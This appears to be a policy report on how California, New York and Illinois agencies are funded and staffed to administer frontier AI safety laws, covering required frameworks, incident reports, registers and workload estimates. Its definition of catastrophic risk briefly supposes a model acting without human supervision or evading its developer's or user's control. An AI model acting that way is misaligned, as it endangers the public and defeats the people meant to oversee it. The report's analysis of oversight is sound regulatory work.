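# State agencies' capacity to administer frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

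## The laws, the documents they produce and the agencies that receive them

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI safety laws, which apply to the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Each law requires developers to write down how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish most of what they write, and report certain serious incidents to a state agency. None of the laws requires state approval before a model is released. Their effect beyond this paperwork depends a good deal on what a handful of state offices can do with the documents.

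California enacted the first of these laws when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It has applied since 1 January 2026. Official papers call it SB 53 or TFAIA, after its formal title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the state's law on 19 December 2025, on condition, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, that legislators pass a set of agreed amendments. She signed the final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial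 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its most demanding requirements take effect a year later.

Older commentary on the RAISE Act can mislead because the act has since been amended. The December 2025 text identified covered companies by the cost of their computing. The National Law Review noted at the time that the amendments would replace this test with a revenue threshold, lower the penalties and create an oversight office. The amended act is much closer to California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats all three states' laws as versions of one template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier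 AI.

### Who the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold through further training. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

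Outsiders cannot easily check either threshold, because only the developer knows exactly how much computation it used and a private company need not publish its accounts. The California Legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to include "external verifiability" among the factors it considers when it reviews these definitions each year. This means that parties other than the developer should be able to tell who is covered. New York and Illinois partly address the problem by requiring registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file that gives its ownership, addresses and three contacts, and the agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. SB 53 has no register, so California's officials have to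 work out for themselves who owes them documents.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Bias, privacy and most other complaints about chatbots fall outside these laws, though other state laws deal with some of them.

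### The four documents

The base document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and comply with. It covers ten topics, including how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and how it manages the risk from its own internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California has required a framework since January 2026. New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's a year later. The wording differs slightly between states. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York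 requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

No agency receives the framework, so officials who want to read it go to the company's website, as the public does. New York's office may consider a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but the statute does not mandate one.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and gives a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all of this in the system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish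 alongside a model.

Only Illinois requires large developers to supply these summaries in machine-readable form, which should help a small staff compare models. From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise assessments made under a framework, although the state does not require that framework until January 2028. This gap probably matters little in practice because California already requires frameworks from the same companies.

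A developer may redact both published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a clause giving the administering agency a routine right to see the full text.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and these reports are not made public. The laws define such incidents in a short list, and most entries require that someone has already been harmed. In California, the developer must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one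 has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer then reports to the appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the office that normally receives the reports. A report can be very brief, with a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and, in the California and New York forms, whether internal use of a model was involved. Members of the public can file reports through the same channel.

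The internal-use summary fills a gap left by the transparency report. These laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff publishes no transparency report about it. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and notifies Cal OES in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. The summaries are confidential and, like the incident reports, exempt from public records laws. Agencies must also limit access to staff who need it, or in New York to those with authorisation, which could make it awkward to show a summary to an outside expert.

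From 2028, Illinois also requires each large developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), published by the law firm Skadden, describes this as a significant step further than the other two states. The auditor may see unredacted material, and within 30 days of receiving the audit report the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. Someone outside the company will therefore read the full text, although the company chooses and pays that person. The statute bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

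### Which agency does what

Each legislature gave the paperwork to an existing agency. Cal OES and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) handle disasters, while New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates banks and insurers. The RAISE Act mentions only "an office" within DFS. That office is now the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

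| State and body | Documents it receives | Main duties and powers |
|---|---|---|
| California: Cal OES | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Reviews developers' incident reports; sends the Legislature and Governor a yearly anonymised report from 1 January 2027; may accept equivalent federal reporting rules |
| California: Attorney General | Reports from developers' safety staff (whistleblowers) | Alone may sue for penalties; yearly anonymised report on whistleblower cases from 1 January 2027 |
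| California: Department of Technology | None | Recommends, by 1 January 2027 and then yearly, whether to update the definitions of who is covered |
| New York: DIGIT, within DFS | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statements | Writes rules; reviews incident reports; publishes the list of registered developers; charges them its costs; fines them for failing to register; yearly report from 1 January 2028 |
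| New York: Attorney General | Whatever DIGIT passes on | May sue for penalties |
| Illinois: IEMA-OHS | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statements; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Reviews incident reports; publishes the list of registered developers; charges fees; fines them for failing to register; yearly report by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois: Attorney General | Incident reports; redacted audit reports from 2028; whistleblower reports | Reviews incident reports alongside IEMA-OHS; alone may sue for the main penalties |

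California separates receiving reports from enforcement most sharply. Cal OES receives incident reports but cannot sue. That power belongs to the Attorney General, who directly receives only what whistleblowers send. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. New York's act directs the receiving office to consider sending both kinds of document to the Attorney General. In Illinois, developers report incidents to the receiving office and the Attorney General at the same time, so no handover is needed.

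In November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead RAISE Act cases and give technical help to other investigations in her office. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also help enforce state laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and harmful intimate images.

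### Trust but verify

The idea behind this arrangement, "trust but verify", comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group of experts wrote in 2025 and which the Legislature cited among its reasons for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers: if they make rules too early they may entrench bad ones, and if they wait for proof they may leave the public exposed. For this reason, and because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and the evidence informs later laws. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES, and other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

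The statutes cover what developers must disclose in much more detail than how the state will verify it. They contain very few safety standards that an official could use to judge a model. Developers must describe how they set their danger thresholds, but no legislature has set one. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate.

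Officials can mainly enforce the commitments a developer makes in its own safety framework. Developers must comply with their frameworks, so a company that commits to testing every model for help with biological weapons before release breaks the law if it skips the test, and the Attorney General can take it to court. A rival whose framework sets the threshold for concern so high that no model ever reaches it may be running a greater risk and still be in full compliance. The other enforceable duties are to produce the required documents, cover the required topics, deliver the documents on time, and avoid materially false or misleading statements. A false statement is not penalized if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

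Checking whether a company did what it said takes less scientific judgement than deciding what the company ought to have said. But each developer writes its own commitments, so agency staff have to learn a different set for every company, and vaguer commitments leave less to check. New York's office has somewhat more discretion than its counterparts because it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, though these would still only require companies to report. California is trying to strengthen verification through a separate system for independent audits of AI models, which Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up in September 2026, according to StateScoop.

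### What counts as capacity

An agency's capacity to check a company's claims consists of money, staff, technical knowledge, legal powers and time. These are poor substitutes for one another. An agency with a budget cannot fill its jobs if no suitable people apply. An excellent engineer who has a two-page summary of a risk assessment, but no power to request the full assessment, may learn only that the company thinks the risk is low.

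Time is the easiest of the five to overlook. The laws require developers to report incidents within 15 days or 72 hours but set no deadline for the agency's review. An official could open an incident report eight months after it arrived and still satisfy the duty to review it.

Some general evidence suggests that state governments are short of money and staff. In a November 2026 survey of state chief information officers, which StateScoop summarised, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. Those figures concern the officials who direct AI initiatives within state government, so they provide little direct evidence about Cal OES or DIGIT.

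The most useful test of capacity is whether an agency can use a document to make a decision it could not otherwise have made. The decision might be to open an investigation, warn a federal agency about a type of attack, ask the legislature to change a definition or, if the evidence supports it, do nothing. An agency that only logs reports and acknowledges receipt would fail this test. The California Legislature appears to have wanted this kind of capacity, since it found that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities. New York's legislators borrowed the sentence but shortened the phrase to "monitor effectively".

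The test may be too strict for frameworks and transparency reports, since disclosure can work without any action by officials. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can read a published framework, and a company that has to publish its promises may take more care to keep them. This argument is much weaker for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which the public never sees. Writing them may make people inside the company more careful, but if the agency doesn't use them, nobody else outside the company can. Such a failure would also be hard to detect, because the yearly reports on incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish anything about the internal-use summaries it receives.

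## Funding and staffing in California

California funds SB 53 mainly through two budget items. Cal OES has two positions and $618,000 a year. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, has eight positions and $2.2 million for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026, then $2.1 million a year. Positions are authorised posts and may be vacant.

Governor Newsom proposed these figures in his 2026-27 budget. When a Senate subcommittee met on 5 March 2026, its staff recommended holding both items open so that members could decide later. Staff recommended the same for the other new laws on the list, so this wasn't a sign of doubt about SB 53. But the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) listed SB 53 among the items that officials would not present at the hearing. The topics for discussion included emergency calls, firearms and online gambling.

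Legislative leaders and the governor announced a final budget agreement on 26 June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), written for a vote planned for 29 June, lists both SB 53 items at the amounts the governor proposed. The money comes from the General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue. SB 53 gives neither agency a way to charge AI companies for the work, so the funding depends on what legislators appropriate each year.

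There is no public sign of a later addition for SB 53, and neither agency appears to have announced whether it has filled its new posts. Cal OES has some outside help from the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises state government. CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)* describes a scheme that places AI science advisors and fellows in Cal OES and the Department of Technology. CCST also advertised for an advisor to work full-time at Cal OES for at least a year, ideally from May 2026. These roles seem to be in addition to the two budgeted positions.

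### How the estimate missed Cal OES

The split of eight positions and two seems to be left over from an earlier version of the bill. In August 2025 the bill gave nearly all the administrative work to the Attorney General, who would have set up the reporting channel, reviewed incident reports, written the yearly report and received summaries of independent audits. The Department of Justice estimated it would need eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and about $2 million a year, including outside consultants, for this work. It told legislators it could not absorb the cost, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

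Legislators then rewrote the bill on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it. They moved incident reporting to Cal OES, a disaster agency, and dropped the audits. Developers would also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, instead of publishing the assessments.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) described the new duties of Cal OES but gave no cost for the agency. It repeated the August estimate, which was based on the Department of Justice reviewing incident reports. In March 2026, Senate budget staff noticed that the Cal OES request didn't match any estimate made while the bill was under debate. The governor's administration explained that the late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the analysis.

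Assembly staff updated their figures for the floor vote. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) put the ongoing cost to Cal OES at possibly "the low millions of dollars annually", depending on staffing, plus perhaps significant one-time spending on the reporting system. If "low millions" means one to three million, Cal OES received between a fifth and three-fifths of the estimated annual cost. At the budget's rate of about $309,000 per position, $1 million would have paid for three people and $2 million for six.

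The Department of Justice lost the job of receiving incident reports but kept the eight positions. It still has to investigate, sue and report each year on whistleblower cases, and litigation against some of the world's richest companies could easily occupy eight people. A simpler explanation for the unchanged number is that the August estimate carried over, since the total barely changed and Senate staff called the request roughly consistent with earlier estimates, though the department may have recalculated and reached the same number. Legislators had also considered paying for AI expertise in the department directly. CalMatters' *SB 69* describes a bill that would have required a dedicated team of legal and technical staff there, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025.

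### Six months without a budget

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the new funding began. The 2025-26 budget predates the governor's signing of the law, and *0690 Office of Emergency Services*, the agency's chapter of the state budget, lists no adjustment for SB 53 that year. Cal OES must have begun the work with existing staff and money.

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gave the work to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), its unit for sharing information about cyber threats. Cal-CSIC hosts the online portal through which companies submit safety incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Using an existing unit was probably the quickest way to start, and a cybersecurity centre is used to handling sensitive reports. However, its staff were probably less familiar with how companies test whether a model could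 help someone make biological weapons.

Cal OES could have received documents well before July. A developer following the default three-month schedule from 1 January would have sent its first internal-use summary around the end of March and its second around the end of June. Six such companies would have sent a dozen summaries before Cal OES had any dedicated funding. Nobody outside the state government can tell how closely anyone read any summaries it received. The Department of Justice was in a similar position, because it had said it could implement the bill only with new funding, and the governor requested funding starting in July.

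### Two positions in a disaster agency

The governor's 2026-27 budget gave Cal OES 1,914 positions and $3 billion. SB 53 accounts for about 0.1% of the positions and 0.02% of the money. Most of the money, $2.4 billion, passes through the programme that manages grants and disaster funding, which has 641 positions. Emergency management has 533. The Senate agenda lists 257 positions for the programme that runs the 9-1-1 system, but this appears to be an error. The previous year's budget lists 477 for that programme and 257 for administration, and the agency's total only adds up with 477.

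A small task needs few people, so these proportions don't prove that SB 53 is underfunded. The other new laws that Cal OES had to implement offer a better comparison. The governor proposed three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing and sheltering pets during evacuations. He proposed two positions and $717,000 in the first year for a "playbook" on sharing information between cybersecurity and AI specialists. Cal OES received slightly less for reviewing reports of catastrophic AI risk than for either of these projects, although the playbook's funding falls to $463,000 in its second year.

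Cal OES's size could help in a crisis. It already has lawyers, IT staff, secure systems and contacts with federal agencies, so the two new SB 53 staff don't have to build any of that. But a disaster agency regularly reassigns people to disasters. The 2025-26 budget records about $19 million for Cal OES to cover overtime, contracts and travel for staff activated during the 2024 wildfires. It is unclear whether the two SB 53 posts would be exempt in a bad fire season.

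Cal-CSIC also has more to do than it did in January. In August 2026 the governor ordered a new AI Cyber Defense Program inside it to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to attacks. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) gives no budget or positions for the program. It also describes federal cuts to cybersecurity help for local governments, which will presumably send more of them to Cal-CSIC. The program might bring in staff who understand AI models and could help with SB 53, but it might equally take up the time of the few existing staff who can do this.

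### The 9-1-1 project

The best-documented evidence on how Cal OES manages technical work is its replacement of the state's emergency call system, which is late and over its original cost estimate. The project, Next Generation 9-1-1, is meant to move calls from equipment designed in the 1980s to an internet-based network. Cal OES first requested money for it in 2018-19 and expected to finish by 2022, at an estimated cost of $132 million over five years and $40 million a year after that. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, including $379 million on monthly running costs, and Cal OES now expects to finish in 2030.

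Cal OES divided the state into four regions and hired four vendors. It connected all of the roughly 450 dispatch centres to the new network for location data and text messages, but only 23 began moving voice calls to it. The agency paused the rollout in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls. A year later it abandoned the regional design for a single statewide one, for which it had no cost estimate.

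The Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, could not tell from Cal OES's account whether the technology had failed or the vendors had been badly coordinated. It recommended that legislators stop the new plan until the agency explained its choices. Legislators instead approved another $141.9 million in June, with conditions. The conditions include up to $8.4 million for project oversight and independent verification, $2 million for an independent technical evaluation and $1 million for an audit. Together these total up to $11.4 million, enough to fund the agency's SB 53 work for 18 years.

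Cal OES's delays on the 9-1-1 project are weak evidence about how well its Cal-CSIC staff will review AI risk summaries. A separate division, Public Safety Communications, runs the 9-1-1 project, while Cal-CSIC belongs to the agency's homeland security work. The tasks also have little in common, since building a phone network requires procurement, engineering and the cooperation of hundreds of dispatch centres, while reviewing a risk summary requires a few people who understand it.

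One finding about the 9-1-1 project does apply to Cal-CSIC's AI work, because it concerns how the agency informs the Legislature. Senate staff wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges" in the project. Dispatchers noticed when calls went missing, and journalists reported it. If Cal-CSIC fell behind on its AI documents, no one outside the agency would notice as the dispatchers did, and legislators would have to rely on the agency to tell them.

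### How much work two people can do

Cal OES has published no workload figures, so the estimate below relies on assumptions. Two people, each working about 1,800 hours a year after leave and holidays, provide about 3,600 hours. SB 53 has no register of large frontier developers, so their number is uncertain. In September 2025 Anthropic named four companies, including itself, that had safety frameworks or something similar, so four is a reasonable low figure and six a plausible middle one. Each company sends four internal-use summaries a year, unless it has chosen another schedule.

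| Task (hours a year) | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Internal-use summaries | 16 at 4 hours: 64 | 24 at 20 hours: 480 | 40 at 60 hours: 2,400 |
| Incident reports from developers | 2 at 20 hours: 40 | 10 at 40 hours: 400 | 30 at 60 hours: 1,800 |
| Reports from the public | 50 at half an hour: 25 | 100 at 1 hour: 100 | 500 at 1 hour: 500 |
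| Yearly report to the Legislature | 150 | 300 | 400 |
| Portal, document security, letters, administration | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **779** | **2,080** | **6,100** |
| Share of 3,600 hours | 22% | 58% | 169% |

Under the middle assumptions, two people are enough, with about 1,500 hours to spare. The heavy case needs between three and four people, close to the lower end of the staffing that the Assembly's "low millions" would have funded. Two positions are therefore not obviously too few, at least for keeping up with incoming submissions.

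The result depends much more on how carefully staff read than on how many companies there are. Doubling the number of developers in the middle case to twelve adds only 480 hours, while spending two weeks on each summary instead of half a week adds 1,440 and brings the total to 98% of the hours two people have available. Half a week is enough to read a short summary, compare it with the previous one and write down questions. Two weeks might be enough for the more useful job of getting answers from the company, consulting a specialist and judging whether its conclusion is justified.

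The table also leaves out work that no statute assigns to Cal OES. To judge whether an internal-use summary makes sense, an official will need to read the company's published framework and the transparency reports for its recent models. At 40 hours for each of six frameworks and 30 hours for each of 20 transparency reports, this reading adds 840 hours to the middle case, bringing it to 81%.

Vacancies and bad timing are the bigger danger. If one of the two posts is unfilled, the middle case needs 116% of the remaining person's time. A serious incident that occupied both people for three months would take only 900 hours, well within the year's total, but a full round of summaries would arrive in the meantime with nobody free to read it. A team of two can't cover for absent or busy colleagues as a larger team can.

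The first visible result will be the agency's yearly report on incidents, due on 1 January 2027. The state's public register of agency reports has a page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists nothing filed so far. A missing report would be easy to spot, but a report filed on time would not show that the office had done more than count the incident reports it received.

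### The Department of Technology's advice

Each year, the Department of Technology will advise on who the law should cover, with the first advice due on 1 January 2027. This advice could affect Cal OES's workload, because the law's definitions determine how many companies must write safety documents.

The September amendments also weakened the process for updating the definition of a large developer. Before the amendments, the Attorney General could have updated it by regulation. Now the department recommends changes and the Legislature has to pass a bill. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change the department recommends this winter would probably not apply before 2028.

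The task requires considerable technical judgement. The law directs the department to align its advice with federal definitions where these fit the law's purposes, and to prefer simple definitions that companies can apply before they begin training. The law also prefers definitions that outsiders can verify, which can conflict with these aims. A threshold based on computation is simple and lets a company know in advance whether it is covered, but outsiders cannot verify it. A revenue threshold is easier to check for a listed company, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is. The expert group whose 2025 report inspired SB 53 had warned against thresholds based on company size, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a highly influential model as a small firm. Business groups repeated this objection when they opposed the bill, and the department now has to weigh it.

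The California Department of Technology relies largely on information that people volunteer. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments through a web form until 1 June 2026 and asked people not to include anything confidential or proprietary. That rule is sensible because the department may publish the responses, but it prevents the form from collecting the facts the department most needs, such as how much computation each company has used. Staff could estimate some of these facts from public research, but they would need someone with the right expertise, whom the CCST placements may provide.

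The Department of Technology's budget for the task is harder to establish than those of the other two agencies. Assembly staff estimated in September 2025 that the work might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The budget items that fund SB 53 at Cal OES and the Department of Justice include nothing for the Department of Technology, which belongs to a different part of the state budget. The register entry for its advice, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed yet. Once a report is filed, its evidence will be a better guide to the department's capacity than its filing date. A recommendation to leave the definitions unchanged could reflect careful study of who is now training large models, or a lack of staff to do that study.

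## Funding and staffing in New York and Illinois

New York budgeted $10.4 million for DIGIT, its AI oversight office, in 2026-27, about 17 times what California gave Cal OES for SB 53, and the RAISE Act lets the state bill large developers for the cost. Hiring has been slower. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the law takes effect. Illinois's resources for administering its own law are much less clear.

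### Why a financial regulator got the job

The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 created no AI office. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The Attorney General would also have enforced the law, as the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. This would have closely resembled California's division of duties between its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General.

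That changed when Hochul negotiated amendments with legislators before signing the bill in December 2025. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the agreement, a new office at the Department of Financial Services (DFS) would administer the law. The office had no settled name at first, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) called it the Office of AI Transparency.

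DFS's cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, requires banks and insurers to maintain a security programme, document how they manage the risk, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act gives AI developers. The department therefore has experience handling urgent, confidential reports.

DFS's supervision of cryptocurrency companies is probably its closest precedent for taking on an unfamiliar industry. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, led that supervision from 2022. She told legislators in February that in that time the department had tripled the team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). However, DFS has licensed cryptocurrency companies since 2015, so this growth came at least seven years after licensing began.

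Financial regulators in different states already exchange confidential information, and Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that one of their platforms could carry AI safety reports between states. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, so New York could probably start sharing them without changing its law.

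The main argument against DFS is that it has no record in AI safety. The three pieces of AI guidance that Asrow told legislators about, all from 2024, dealt with insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at cryptocurrency companies, and cybersecurity. An official could know these subjects well without knowing how to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The homeland security division would have known more about biological and chemical attacks, though probably no more about AI models.

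DFS also can't use its most distinctive skill under the RAISE Act. Its examiners supervise banks by inspecting the banks' records, but the act gives DIGIT no power to examine AI developers. Under the act, DFS will assess developers only in the sense of charging them money. Some coverage implies that the office will evaluate developers' safety. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, for instance, makes it "responsible for assessing large frontier AI developers".

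Asrow's testimony also shows how much else the department has to do. She spent most of it on matters such as car and home insurance, health coverage and fraud. She gave DIGIT two sentences, which presented it as part of the governor's work on online safety and did not mention frontier models. She called it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", which leaves open how much help DIGIT's staff can expect from the rest of the department. DFS seems well suited to registration, billing and rule-writing, but there is much less reason to think it can judge a developer's risk assessment without hiring kinds of staff it has never employed.

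### What DIGIT costs and who pays

Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT in 2026-27. Legislators cut the request by $10.8 million, or about half, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). The report lists no other cut to DFS's operating budget.

The same budget dropped Hochul's plan for DFS to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. If she meant DIGIT to run that programme, the cut may have removed the programme's costs and left the RAISE Act money intact. If not, legislators halved the resources of an office whose duties they had just finalised. The Senate report gives no reason for the cut, but the data broker explanation seems somewhat more likely, since $21.2 million is a lot for an office that would oversee perhaps half a dozen companies.

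The $10.4 million is a spending limit for the fiscal year from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, and the RAISE Act will be in force for only the last three months of that year. On paper, DIGIT also has a broader remit than the RAISE Act, since Asrow described it as the state's central body for "digital safety and technological governance". The whole sum is therefore not New York's annual budget for frontier AI.

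The budget report doesn't say how many posts DIGIT will have, but DFS's overall costs allow a rough estimate. *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), by the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, put the department's workforce at 1,441 and its proposed operating budget at $471 million, or about $327,000 per employee, including rent, computers and contractors. At that rate, $10.4 million would pay for about 32 people for a year. The real number could be much lower, because a new office has to buy systems and may rely on consultants. Even ten people would be five times the two posts that Cal OES has for SB 53.

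The RAISE Act requires New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, even if they sell no financial products. DFS already funds most of its operations through yearly charges on banks and insurers.

The act does not say what each company's share should be proportional to. If DFS split the full $10.4 million equally among six companies, each would pay about $1.7 million, which is 0.35% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for coverage. If DFS instead charged in proportion to revenue, a company with 1% of the group's total revenue would pay $104,000. Either amount would probably be minor for a large AI company, but smaller ones have reason to care which method DFS chooses.

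Charging the companies protects DIGIT from some budget problems, because legislators save little tax money by cutting an office that taxpayers don't fund. But legislators still decide how much DIGIT may spend, and they made their cut in May, two months after Hochul signed the act that lets DFS charge for the work. The charge can pay only for work under the RAISE Act, so any other work the state gives DIGIT will need another source of money.

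DFS's funding also depends on the RAISE Act surviving. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California acts possible prime targets. If a court blocked the whole RAISE Act, DFS would presumably lose its power to charge developers. Cal OES's money comes from general taxation and would continue until legislators withdrew it.

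### A deputy director and a portal

DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. His background suits the office's first tasks, which are mostly legal and administrative, but the office's technical AI knowledge will depend on whom DFS hires next.

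His appointment came 178 days after Hochul signed the final version of the act. The late budget explains part of the delay, since the Senate published its summary of the adopted budget on 27 May, eight weeks into the fiscal year. DFS as a whole has no difficulty hiring. According to the PEF analysis, the department expected to fill 244 jobs in a year, or about 20 a month, and Asrow told legislators that its insurance fraud bureau had grown by 28% in six months. DIGIT may have needed longer because it wanted a senior person in a field where private companies pay very well.

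DFS opened its registration portal 50 days after the announcement, so other staff must have been working on the act before Gilman arrived, or alongside him. To have 30 people in place by 1 January, the department would have had to hire two a week from the day of the announcement.

DIGIT probably doesn't need 30 people on the first day. Under the middle assumptions used above for Cal OES, receiving and reading a year's documents takes a little over one person's time. DIGIT also has to run a register, send bills and perhaps write rules, but five or six people could probably do the required work at a basic level. Developers on the default schedule will not owe their first internal-use summaries until around the end of March. But incident reports could arrive on the first day, and new staff will be learning the job while they set up its procedures.

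If the office were badly understaffed when the duties begin in January 2027, outsiders would have few ways to notice. A late list of registered companies would be one sign. The first yearly report is not due until 1 January 2028.

### The register of developers

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that DFS opened registration on 10 November 2026. That gave companies 52 days to file before the law takes effect. To keep operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file and pay its share of DFS's costs.

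The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the act on registration, requires a developer to give its addresses, owners, three contacts and every name under which it does business. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, it must name everyone who holds 5% or more, and everyone who held that much in the past five years. A listed company must name only those who hold 50% or more. Most large listed companies have no such owner, so they would have no owners to name, and a private developer that went public could disclose much less than before. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially.

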